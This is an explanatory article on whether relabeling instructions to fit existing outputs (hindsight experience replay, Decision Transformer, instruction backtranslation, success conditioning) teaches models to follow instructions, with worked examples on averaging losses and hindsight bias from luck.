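# Does relabeling instructions to fit existing outputs teach models to follow instructions?

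## What is instruction relabeling, and what would count as following an instruction?

Instruction relabeling is a way of making training data for AI systems that take instructions. A relabeler (a person, a program or another model) looks at an existing output and writes an instruction that the output happens to satisfy. A model then trains on the pair as though the instruction had come first. In most datasets of this kind, the instruction does come first, and a person or a machine then tries to carry it out. Researchers have used relabeling with robot movements, games, web pages and the failed attempts of language models.

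Take a household robot. Its owner says "fetch the cup", and the robot comes back with a plate. As an attempt at fetching a cup, the episode is a failure. As a demonstration of how to fetch a plate it is faultless, so an engineer files the recording under "fetch the plate" and trains the robot on it. Real cases look much like this one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, told a robot to put a green container in a bowl. On one attempt it put tape in the bowl instead, and a second model, which takes video as input and writes text, relabeled the recording "put the tape in the bowl". (VLA stands for vision-language-action: a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.)

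There is reason to doubt that a robot trained on such recordings will fetch the cup next time. In every relabeled pair, the instruction matches the output only because somebody fitted it afterwards. The robot brought the plate without anyone asking for it, so the relabeled data contain no examples of an output produced because of its instruction.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from the current situation. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as input, so in the same kitchen it can choose different movements depending on whether the goal is the cup or the plate. A *reward* is a number that scores what just happened, and the *return* is the total reward over one attempt. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its expected return. Supervised training needs no reward; it takes examples that pair an input with an answer and adjusts the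 model to make those answers more probable. When the answers are recorded actions, supervised training is imitation.

### Swap the goal, recompute the reward

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for changing goals that let an agent apply what it learned for one goal to others. The version of this idea in general use today is hindsight experience replay, which a team at OpenAI introduced in 2017. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call it "ubiquitous" for tasks where the only reward comes from reaching the goal.

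Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss. But the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, and that is worth knowing. Their method goes as follows:

1. Pick a goal, let the current policy try to reach it, and record every step.
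2. Store each step in memory with the original goal and the reward it earned.
3. Store the step again with a different goal, in the simplest version the situation in which the attempt ended, and recompute the reward as if that had been the goal all along.
4. Draw random batches from memory and run ordinary reinforcement learning on them, which here means improving an estimate of the return that each action leads to, given the situation and the goal.

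The swap in step 3 is legitimate because the player's goal affects how they hit the puck but not how the puck slides once it is hit.

Their first experiment is a toy problem in which the agent is given a string of *n* bits and a random target string. Each action flips one bit, an attempt lasts *n* steps, and every step earns a reward of −1 until the string matches the target. The reward gives the agent no sign that it is getting close. At 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an untrained agent practically never hits the target and has only rewards of −1 to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that smarter exploration does not help, because the problem is the number of states, not a lack of variety among the ones the agent visits. With relabeling, at least half of the attempts in memory contain a success. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the task only up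 to 13 bits (8,192 strings). With hindsight experience replay, the same algorithm solved it up to 50 bits (about 10<sup>15</sup> strings).

The method also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabeling, but did all three almost perfectly with it.

In these experiments, the original goals stay in memory alongside the swapped ones, and the originals matter. When Andrychowicz and colleagues stored more than eight swapped goals for each original, performance fell. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found something similar after adding the method to AlphaZero, an algorithm that plans by searching ahead. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabeled samples and became unstable with too many. Relabeled failures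 seem to work best as a supplement to attempts at the original goals.

### Drop the reward and imitate

A simpler family of methods doesn't use a reward. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, observe that any attempt, however bad, is a successful demonstration of how to get to wherever it ended up. Their method commands a goal, collects an attempt, relabels it with what it reached, and trains the policy to imitate the relabeled attempt. It then repeats these steps with the updated policy. Since every later state can serve as a goal for every earlier one, one 50-step attempt yields 1,225 training examples.

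Unlike hindsight experience replay, this method does not estimate returns. Hindsight experience replay also keeps a failed attempt in its data as a failure, whereas this method discards the original goal after each attempt, so its training set contains only successes. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if every action has one fixed result and the data cover every possibility, a model that imitates the data perfectly also reaches goals as well as possible. Later researchers have been less optimistic about cases where these conditions don't hold. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GCHR* that methods of this sort stay biased toward past experience, though they add that hindsight experience replay may introduce a bias of its own.

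The goals so far have been states of the world, such as a position on a table. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, added written instructions as goals. Human operators played with a simulated robot, with no assigned task. Other people then watched short clips of this play and wrote the instruction they would have given to get the robot from the first frame to the last. Less than 1% of the data had these instructions. For the rest, the goal was the final image of the clip. One policy learned from both kinds of goal by imitation alone.

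A goal can also be a number. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) took recorded attempts at games and simulated locomotion and labeled each step with the return, meaning the total reward from that step to the end of the attempt. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict each action from the returns, situations and actions so far. To use the trained model, the operator enters the return they want. After each action, the reward earned is subtracted from that number, so a request for 100 becomes 70 if the first action earns 30. This is a return-conditioned model, and its instruction amounts to "act as in an attempt that scores this much".

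The model responds to that instruction. On every task Chen and colleagues tried, the return it obtained correlated highly with the return they requested. It is less clear how much the request improves performance. In one test, an agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. After training on 1,000 attempts made of random actions, the model succeeded 71.8% of the time, against 3.1% for random action. A model that was given no return and imitated only the successful attempts reached 69.9%, so requesting a high return helped about as much as discarding the failures. On Atari games with little data, requesting a high return beat every such filter on three of four games.

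Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, treat both goals and returns as outcomes, meaning anything that can be computed from the record of an attempt. The observed actions serve as demonstrations for the observed outcome. This method has various names in the literature and can be described as "outcome-conditioned imitation".

### The same procedure with text

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) generated instructions for web text that had not been written in response to a prompt. They first trained a model on 3,200 human-written instruction-answer pairs to predict the instruction from the answer, then used it to generate a candidate instruction for each of 502,000 passages. Many candidates were poor, so a model trained on the original pairs graded every new pair on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept only the best, about 42,000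 in the strictest selection. They trained a model on these and the original pairs to produce answers from instructions, used this improved model to grade the new pairs again, and trained once more. Discarding the bad pairs is called curation. The rest of the method is imitation, with web authors' text in place of the robot's actions.

Language models that act as agents, browsing websites or calling software tools, also produce failures worth relabeling. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the price cap. The agent missed its target but completed a correct comparison of the suppliers. One language model writes a new user request that the comparison satisfies, and a different model must confirm that the request fits the comparison.

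| Method | Who made the output | What the relabeler supplies | How the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight experience replay | The learning agent, aiming at another goal | A new goal and its reward | Reinforcement learning on old and new goals |
| Goal-conditioned supervised learning | The learning agent, aiming at another goal | A new goal | Imitation |
| Decision Transformer | Earlier agents, good and bad | The return still to come | Imitation |
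| Captioned robot play | Human operators with no set task | An image or a written instruction | Imitation |
| Instruction backtranslation | Authors of web pages | A written instruction | Imitation after curation |
| Xu and colleagues' robot method | The learning robot, under another instruction | A new instruction and its reward | Reinforcement learning on old and new instructions |

The last column matters most for what follows. A method with a reward can learn that an action was a bad way to get something, but a method that only imitates can't, because relabeling makes every example a success.

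### Doing what was asked, and doing what was done

In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) distinguish prediction from control. Outcome-conditioned imitation learns to predict which action the agent took, given the situation and what happened later. The user wants the model to make the outcome happen, which is a control problem. A perfect predictor starts from the action probabilities of the behaviour policy (whatever process produced the data) and, following Bayes' rule, reweights them by how often the outcome followed each action. Sometimes the reweighted probabilities are exactly what the user needs, but Eysenbach and colleagues construct a case in which imitation leaves the policy worse at its tasks than the one that generated the data.

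Instruction following here means producing what the instruction asks for because the instruction asks for it. The "because" can be read as a claim about what happens when the instruction changes, which anyone can check without knowing whether the model understands or intends anything. Familiar requests often don't distinguish instruction following from imitation. An imitator told to fetch the cup will repeat what preceded the arrival of cups in the past, and a cup will usually arrive. Four tests look at cases where imitation and instruction following can lead to different results.

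One way to test whether a model follows instructions is to change the instruction, keep the situation the same, and see whether the output changes to fit the new request. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does this with robot models, giving them a different but feasible task in a scene they had trained on. The best model compared, π0.5, completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and went ahead with the old one in 60.9%. On the standard version of the same benchmark, it succeeds 96.9% of the time. A model can therefore score highly on familiar instructions without reliably following new ones. The result isn't evidence against relabeling, because these models had learned from ordinary demonstrations.

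Another test is whether a model gets the requested result reliably when luck affects the outcome. Suppose one option always pays a dollar, while a gamble sometimes pays a dollar but loses money on average. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a return-conditioned model told to earn the dollar will gamble some of the time, however much data it was trained on, because some of the past attempts that earned a dollar were gambles. Someone trying to earn the dollar would choose the guaranteed dollar, and a model that follows instructions should too.

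A request may also call for a combination that the data lack. For example, the data might include recordings of a robot going from the hall to the kitchen, and others of it going from the kitchen to the study, but none that start in the hall and end in the study. A model could still make the trip if it were able to join parts of different past attempts. The literature calls this "stitching", though "recombination" is a plainer term. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) treats it as generalisation to pairs of start and goal that never occur together in training, and reports that supervised methods failed on datasets built to test for it.

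Finally, a model has to be tested on the original request, such as fetching the cup. Relabeling turns every failure into a success by changing what counts as success, so success on relabeled instructions doesn't show whether the model has got better at the original task. Xu and colleagues tested their physical robot on the task it had first failed, and its success rate rose from 0% to 56%, though the training used reward as well as relabeling. Ding collected failures on 612 web tasks and evaluated the trained models on 200 others, which guards against a model that has merely memorised its relabeled attempts.

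The first candidate, the bit-flipping agent, passes three of the four tests. Each attempt had a new random target, so an agent that succeeds at 50 bits must be changing its behaviour with the request. With 10<sup>15</sup> possible strings, the pairing of start and target was almost certainly new each time. The score counted the target that the experimenters had commanded, not one chosen afterwards. The fourth test, which concerns luck, never arose because a flip always flips the bit. However, the agent learned from reward, with the original goals still in memory, so its success is poor evidence for what imitation can do alone.

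## What does a model learn when it imitates relabeled data?

A hypothetical library has 1,000 short texts, 900 in prose and 100 in verse. A relabeler writes an instruction for each one. For half of the poems, the instruction includes the words "in verse"; for the other half, it mentions something else, such as the subject. The relabeler also mistakenly writes "in verse" for a tenth of the prose texts. So 140 texts have an instruction that asks for verse, but only 50 of them are poems and the other 90 are prose.

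If a model trains on all 1,000 pairs until it matches them perfectly, a user who asks it for verse will get verse 50 times in 140, or 36% of the time.

This relabeler is five times as likely to write "in verse" for a poem as for a piece of prose, but prose is nine times as common, so the wrong "in verse" labels outnumber the correct ones. A million texts in the same proportions would give the same 36%, and a bigger model would only match that figure more closely. If the relabeler got only 1% of the prose wrong, the model would write verse when asked for it 50 times in 59, or 85% of the time. With 500 texts of each kind and the original error rate, the figure would be 83%.

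The instruction has some effect. With no instruction, a model of this library writes verse 10% of the time. Asking for verse more than triples that rate, but the model still usually writes something other than verse.

### The formula behind the 36%

A model trained by imitation scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the probability it assigns to output *y* given instruction *x* is therefore the share of *y* among all outputs labeled *x*.

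Write *p(y)* for how common the output is in the data, and *q(x|y)* for the probability that the relabeler, having seen *y*, writes *x*. The number of pairs that contain both is proportional to the product of the two, so

p(y | x) = p(y) · q(x | y) / p(x)

where *p(x)* is the share of all pairs that carry the instruction *x*. It is the same for every output, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule. In the library, it weighs 0.1 × 0.5 for verse against 0.9 × 0.1 for prose, which is 5 to 9.

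For an agent that takes actions, the formula is the same with different letters. Let *s* be the situation, *a* the action and *e* the outcome that the relabeler turned into an instruction. Let β be the behaviour policy. The trained policy is

π(a | s, e) = β(a | s) · P(e | s, a) / P(e | s)

The trained policy is the behaviour policy reweighted by outcomes. An action that the behaviour policy never took keeps a probability of zero, even if it would have been useful.

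*P(e|s,a)* also depends on what past agents did after the action. If robots that turned into the kitchen usually wandered out again without a cup, turning into the kitchen gets a low probability of leading to a cup, even though a competent robot would have found one there. In reinforcement learning, the *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the probability of the future outcome equals the behaviour policy's Q-value for a reward given when the outcome occurs. So a model that only imitates does learn something about which actions work. But it only favours better actions in proportion to how much better they are, and it always chooses one action only when the alternatives never produced the outcome.

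### When is this the right thing to learn?

In one case, Bayes' rule gives exactly the policy a user would want. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that receives a request, attempts it, and then gets a teacher's description of what it did. In one example, the request was to enter a house, go left and stop outside the bathroom. The agent wandered off, and the teacher described its path as a walk through the living room toward a pool table. The agent then trained on that description paired with that path.

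Their derivation is the text formula above with two conditions. Each attempt must be as common in the data as it would be if an ideal agent were serving people's real requests, and the teacher must describe each attempt the way those people would have requested it. If both conditions hold, imitating the relabeled attempts amounts to imitating the ideal agent.

The library fails the second condition, because nobody who wanted the prose would have asked for verse. Most relabeled datasets also fail the first. The mix of web pages depends on what people chose to write, and a beginner's robot recordings mostly show a beginner's movements. Nguyen and colleagues address this by shifting the data toward the requests during training. The agent explores at first, and later it mostly attempts the requests it is given. This was about as successful as learning from demonstrations on a navigation task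 and 4% less successful on a word-editing task, but it took five to nine times as many training episodes. They also prove that a version of the method converges to near-optimal behaviour for tasks with a single decision and a perfectly consistent teacher.

One could also drop *p(y)*. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) defines the ideal response to an instruction as the one the teacher would most probably label with that instruction. In the library, that means always writing verse, however much prose there is, because the teacher would give verse that label 50% of the time and prose only 10%. Their algorithm gets the same kind of relabeled pairs as an imitator, but uses them to estimate *q*. It then picks the response with the highest estimate plus a bonus for responses whose estimates are uncertain.

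However, Misra and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm's total shortfall in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of possible responses. That number is enormous for paragraphs or robot movements. Their algorithm avoids this bound by assuming that a small number of features captures how the teacher labels responses. Another worry is that maximising *q* relies entirely on the relabeler's judgement. If the relabeler always labeled some odd kind of prose "in verse", the maximiser would write that prose when asked for verse, and never a poem. An imitator, for better or worse, stays close to texts that people have written.

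### Pool the requests, then improve

So far, β has been a fixed property of the data. But some methods, such as Ghosh and colleagues', relabel a model's own attempts, which it produced while already responding to instructions. What happens to the model's existing skill when relabeling replaces the original instructions?

Eysenbach and colleagues answer this by splitting each round of relabeling and imitation into two steps:

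1. *Averaging.* Pool everything the model did in a situation, whatever it was trying to do at the time. This replaces one policy for each task with a single policy for all of them.
2. *Improvement.* For each task, take that pooled policy and multiply each action's probability by its Q-value for the task.

The improvement step either helps or does no harm. The averaging step can do a lot of harm because it erases the difference between how the model acted when told to fetch a cup and when told to fetch a plate. The improvement step then has to rebuild that difference from the outcomes alone.

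In their illustration, there is one situation, the action is a point on a line, and two tasks come up equally often. The model starts with a decent policy for each task. After one round of averaging and improvement, it gets about 13% less reward than it did at the start, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller case that can be worked out by hand. We can picture it as two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp 60% of the time and the other lamp 40% of the time, and users ask for the two lamps equally often. The best policy is to press the requested lamp's own button, which succeeds 60% of the time.

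Users ask for each lamp half the time, so when that policy's attempts are relabeled, the pooled data contain equal numbers of presses of each button. Among the attempts that lit the left lamp, 60% used the left button and 40% used the right one. The retrained model copies those proportions when someone asks for the left lamp, so its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The original policy was the best possible, at 60%, and one round of training lowered its success rate by 8 percentage points. This drop happens only because the buttons are unreliable. With reliable buttons, only one button could have lit each lamp.

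Averaging isn't always bad. Eysenbach and colleagues note that if the tasks call for similar actions, pooling them gives more data about the same thing and makes the estimates less noisy. If the tasks take the agent to entirely different places, pooling changes nothing, since no situation has attempts from more than one task. Averaging does harm when tasks pass through the same situations but need different actions there. Kitchen robots face this problem all the time, and so do language models, which can receive any instruction before they have written anything.

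### A very cautious improvement

Russo (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. He studies *success conditioning*, which means collecting attempts, keeping the successful ones and training a model to imitate them. He proves that performance cannot fall if the imitation is exact.

The formula above applies here with success as the only outcome. *Q(s,a)* is the chance of success after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V(s)* is the average of that chance over the actions the behaviour policy takes. The new policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by *Q(s,a)/V(s)*. An action that succeeds 20% more often than average becomes 20% more probable.

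For a single decision, the guarantee takes one line to prove. The old success rate is the average of *Q*, and the new one is the average of *Q*² divided by the average of *Q*. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the new rate is at least as high as the old. For longer tasks, the same improvement holds in every situation, and Russo shows that the improvements extend to the final success rate.

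Russo then shows that success conditioning exactly solves a *trust-region* problem, although nobody designed it as an optimiser. Trust-region methods look for the policy with the largest estimated improvement within some distance of the current policy, because the estimate becomes unreliable further out. Here the distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over actions drawn from the old policy. An engineer usually has to choose how far the policy may move, but in success conditioning the data determine the limit, through a quantity Russo calls *action-influence*.

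Action-influence measures how much the choice of action matters to success. It is the variance of *Q* across the behaviour policy's actions, divided by the square of its mean. Russo proves that in every situation three quantities are equal:

- the relative improvement, meaning how much the chance of success rises if the new policy makes this one decision and the old policy makes the rest
- the χ² distance between the new policy and the old one
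- the action-influence.

The policy changes exactly as much as it improves. When the choice of action has made little difference to success in the past, success conditioning barely changes the policy.

Russo's example is a choice between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy plays each machine half the time and wins at a rate of 0.5. After success conditioning, the policy plays the better machine 50.5% of the time. Its winning rate rises to 0.50005, whereas always playing the better machine would give 0.505. One round closes 1% of the gap, even though it would be easy to tell from this much data which machine is better.

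The same identity applies to the library if we count a text as a success when the relabeler would write "in verse" for it. A random text from the library succeeds 14% of the time. When a user asks for verse, the model trained on the relabeled pairs succeeds 24% of the time, and the best possible rate is 50%. One round closes 29% of the gap between the random text and the best possible rate, far more than with the slot machines, because poems and prose differ so much in how often the relabeler gives them that label.

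Since the distance between the old and new models equals the improvement, anyone with both can estimate it without running new attempts, by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to the successful attempts already collected.

The χ² distance also puts an especially tight limit on how often success conditioning can take rare actions. If the behaviour policy takes an action with a small probability δ, a new policy within a fixed χ² limit can raise that probability only to roughly √δ. A limit on the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence would allow about 1/log(1/δ). Ignoring constants, an action that the old policy took once in a million times could rise to 0.1% under the χ² limit and 7% under the Kullback–Leibler limit.

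The guarantee covers exact success conditioning, which real training only approximates. For text, where each word the model chooses is added to the page, Russo bounds the resulting change in the success rate by √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss. An excess of 0.02 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, many times the gain in the slot-machine example. The guarantee also applies only to the definition of success used to select the data. When that definition is a stand-in for what the user wants, Russo shows that the benefit depends on how closely the two match in how they rank actions, and that it can be negative. If a relabeler wrote "in verse" more often for prose than for poems, training would improve the model's score with the relabeler but lead the model to produce less verse.

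### Two theorems, two starting points

One paper proves that performance never falls, and the other proves that it can. Both results can hold because the papers compare the same new policy with different old ones. The lamp example shows both comparisons. After one round, the new model succeeds 52% of the time. This is better than the pooled policy, which presses each button half the time whatever the request and succeeds 50% of the time. But it is worse than the model that produced the data, which was told which lamp to light and succeeded 60% of the time.

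Russo's theorem concerns the rise from 50 to 52, while Eysenbach and colleagues' counterexample concerns the drop from 60 to 52. They also prove the reassuring result, but call it an "apples-to-oranges comparison" because it compares a policy that receives a task with one that doesn't.

The relevant comparison depends on where the data came from. In instruction backtranslation, the people who wrote the web pages weren't responding to the instructions a relabeler later invents, so there is no earlier instructed policy to lose, and Russo's starting point is the natural one. When a relabeler replaces a user's request that an agent was already attempting, the starting point is the original agent, and the loss relative to it is real.

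### Does repetition fix it?

If one round does too little, the obvious remedy is to collect attempts with the new policy, relabel them, and train again. Whether this works depends mostly on how many different instructions there are.

Repeated relabeling works when there is only one instruction. Suppose users ask the library model only for verse. After each round, the relabeler labels the new texts, and the next model trains on those labeled "in verse". A poem is five times as likely as other text to get that label, so each round multiplies the odds of verse by five. The share of verse rises from 10% to 36%, then 74%, then 93%.

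Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, settle a question Russo had left open. They prove that in a broad class of problems, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy already took. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but convergence is fast only if the best action is clearly better than the next best. With Russo's slot machines, each round multiplies the odds of playing the better machine by about 1.02, so the policy needs about 230 rounds to play it 99% of the time.

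For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun prove a much weaker bound. The number of rounds grows at most as a power of 1/ε, where the exponent depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. This bound covers the worst case, and typical problems may need fewer rounds. But standard algorithms that estimate values and pick the best action need only a logarithmic number of steps on the same problems. Brun and Sun see some merit in the slowness because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour. The policy also keeps trying every action it began with, so it continues to gather evidence about all of them.

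Part of this result was already known for *reward-weighted regression*, an older method that trains a policy to imitate its own past actions, weighting each action by the return that followed. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that its update multiplies the old policy by *Q/V*, as success conditioning does. They prove that the policy improves every round and converges to the best policy, provided that all rewards are positive and the model can represent any policy. Brun and Sun mainly add the explicit count of rounds.

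Eysenbach and colleagues show that relabeling and imitating is the same as reward-weighted regression if the relabeler marks each situation "high reward" with a probability equal to its reward and "low reward" otherwise, and all data is collected by asking for high reward. This method then has the same guarantee, because only one request is made and there is nothing to average.

With many instructions, the guarantee no longer holds. In the library example, if users request each instruction as often as the relabeler wrote it, 140 out of 1,000 requests ask for verse, and these produce 50 poems. The other 860 requests don't mention verse but produce another 50 poems, because half of the original poems had instructions that didn't mention verse. The new collection has 100 poems and 900 pieces of prose, just like the old one, so training on it gives the same model. After any number of rounds,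 a request for verse still gets verse 36% of the time.

The model can also get worse. Eysenbach and colleagues repeat the procedure on a problem with three actions and three tasks. Only the first action solves the first task, so the model soon always takes it on that task, and that action fills a growing part of the pool. The third action is best for the third task, where it works 40% of the time, but the first action works 30% of the time. The first action is so common in the pool that the third action's slightly higher success rate can't make up for it. The model ends up with the best policy for the first task but worse policies for the other two than it began with.

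In the same way, a common task can keep a model from learning a rare one. In their navigation problem, the experimenters commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. With repeated relabeling, the agent learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, where imitating the pooled actions kept sending it the wrong way.

Repetition with many goals can still work despite these failures. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it converges to optimal policies when every action has one fixed result. They also show that behaviour stays near-optimal when the environment is close enough to meeting that condition. For unlimited repetition, however, their proofs cover only some special cases and a variant that mixes a little random action into each new policy. Elsewhere, a tiny change in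 the environment can change performance abruptly.

The relabeler introduces chance into text generation, even though a word added to a page stays there. Misra and colleagues point out that a teacher can describe the same response in many ways. Variation in phrasing alone is harmless, since it affects all suitable outputs alike. Variation does damage when outputs that don't fit an instruction are sometimes labeled with it anyway, as the prose was in the library.

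### Dividing out the average

Since averaging causes the trouble, Eysenbach and colleagues propose to undo it. They train two models on the same data. One is the usual model, which sees the relabeled outcome. The other sees no outcome and learns only what the pooled policy does. Dividing the first model's probability for an action by the second's cancels the pooled policy and leaves something proportional to the Q-value. They then multiply this ratio by the policy that the agent was following for the requested task before the pooling:

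new policy ∝ (policy with outcome / policy without outcome) × old policy for this task

In the library, a request for verse makes verse 3.6 times as probable as it is without one, and prose 0.71 times as probable. The ratio of those numbers is five, which is the relabeler's preference for verse over prose once the library's excess of prose is removed. The correction raises how often the model writes verse from 36% to 74%. This matches a round in which users ask only for verse, even though users are still making all the other requests.

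To prove that the corrected method converges, Eysenbach and colleagues also add a filter, which they left out of their experiments. The filter lets an attempt made for one task serve as an example of another only if the policies for the two tasks would have produced it with similar probability. Otherwise, the Q-values describe what happens when an agent with different aims continues the attempt.

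The correction made little difference on the benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues had used, with a median improvement of 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the data, the median improvement rose to 149% with mostly poor actions and to 62% with goals from a narrow part of the usual range. They suspect that existing benchmarks happen to be easy for plain relabeling because their actions and goals are spread almost evenly, which is seldom true of data from real use.

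## When does relabeling mistake luck for skill?

A model that imitates relabeled data gives an action credit each time the requested outcome followed it, including the times when the outcome was a fluke. Hindsight bias is the error of crediting an action with an outcome that chance produced. (Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to find an event predictable once they know it happened.)

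Paster and colleagues demonstrate the error with a small gambling game. The player chooses among three actions, and the training data come from 100,000 steps of random play.

| Action | Share of the data | Payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | One third | A win or a loss | About −5 |
| Second gamble | One third | 1 half the time, −6 half the time | −2.5 |
| Safe action | One third | 1 every time | 1 |

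The first gamble never pays exactly 1, so the plays that earned 1 come from the other two actions. Every safe play earned it, and so did half the plays of the second gamble. Among the plays with a return of 1, two thirds therefore took the safe action and one third gambled. A return-conditioned model copies these proportions. When someone asks it for 1, it gambles a third of the time, and its average payoff is

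2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The safe action would have earned 1 every time.

In the plays labeled 1, the second gamble never loses, because all its losses are labeled −6. The model copies the bets from those plays but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

The request still has some effect. The random player earned exactly 1 in half of all plays, and the model does so in five out of six. This fits Russo's guarantee that the requested outcome never becomes rarer. But the guarantee doesn't cover the remaining one in six plays, in which the model loses 6.

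Asking for a higher payoff makes the model do worse. Only plays that took the first gamble earned its winning payoff, so a model asked for that payoff takes the gamble every time and loses about 5 on average.

More data can't fix this, because the one-third share of gambles comes from the odds of the game and the habits of the random player. With a larger dataset, we would only estimate that share more precisely. Paster and colleagues also found that more data didn't help in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where using all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned model.

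### Which requests can a model reliably fulfil?

Paster and colleagues call a goal *consistently achievable* if a model that receives it as a request produces it every time. They assume unlimited data, exact imitation and a goal that occurs at least sometimes in the data. Under those assumptions, they prove that a goal is consistently achievable if and only if

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, final outcome)

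The condition is that if someone knows what has happened so far in an attempt, including the latest action, learning how the attempt ended tells them nothing more about the environment's response. The second gamble breaks this condition. Someone who knows only that the player took it gives a win a 50% chance, but becomes certain of a win after learning that the player ended up with 1.

The condition depends on the data as well as the game. If the random player had never chosen the second gamble, only the safe action could have produced a payoff of 1, and a model asked for that payoff would get it every time.

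The history in the formula has to include the whole attempt so far. An earlier version of the proof used only the latest state and action, but Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues found a counterexample.

### Label the attempt with what it usually earns

The theorem suggests a remedy, which is to relabel attempts with something that chance can't affect. Paster and colleagues call their method ESPER, and it has three steps:

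1. A neural network sorts the recorded attempts into groups. A second network tries to predict the environment's next state, and training penalises the first network whenever knowing the group makes that prediction easier. The groups must also help to predict the agent's actions, or the first network could put everything in one group.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each group.
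3. A return-conditioned model trains on these averages in place of the returns that the attempts actually earned.

In the gambling game, a good grouping puts all plays of the same action together. A winning play of the second gamble then gets the label −2.5, the average for its group, and only the safe plays get the label 1.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer, which uses the actual returns, and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The best possible average return on every task is 1.

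| Task | Actual returns | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling score of −0.02 is close to the predicted −0.17, given how much the runs varied.

The same mistake can arise in a game of skill such as Connect Four. The first player can always force a win with careful play. But the opponent in this test had a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column, so a player could sometimes win just by stacking four pieces there. Half of the recorded games came from a near-perfect player and half from one who only stacked the right column. Both kinds of win carry the same return, so a model given only the return can't distinguish the skilled wins it should copy from the lucky ones. With a simpler network in place of the transformer, the score from actual returns fell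 to 0.24, while ESPER still scored 0.99.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. Paster and colleagues tested it only on returns, and they note that an average may suit other goals less well. The average of "fetch the cup" and "fetch the plate", for example, is hard to define. To get the same protection with written instructions, a relabeler would have to describe what attempts like the recorded one usually lead to, and a single recording doesn't show that.

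### How much chance is too much?

Few real tasks are as random as a bet. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, measure how much a small amount of chance can cost. Suppose an attempt lasts *H* steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Their first theorem concerns a model that fits unlimited data perfectly:

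requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where the returns are averages over starting situations. The theorem has three conditions:

- *Coverage.* From every starting situation, at least a share α of the recorded attempts earned the requested return.
- *Near determinism.* Every action in every situation has one usual result, and the chance of anything else is at most ε.
- *Consistent requests.* After each step, the requested return falls by the reward just earned, as it does in Decision Transformer.

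If nothing is random, ε and the shortfall are both zero. A model asked for the best possible return then behaves optimally, if that return occurs in the data.

When outcomes depend slightly on chance, the guarantee depends heavily on coverage, the share of recorded attempts that earned the requested return. For example, if attempts last ten steps and one action in a thousand misfires, 10% coverage limits the shortfall to 1.2 out of a possible 10. With 1% coverage, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return. Excellent results tend to be rare in recorded data, so the guarantee is weakest for the requests users most want to make.

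Sometimes the user can avoid the problem by asking for a lower reward. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, while a gamble gives 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. A model asked for 1 always gambles, but it always takes the safe action if asked for 0.99 instead.

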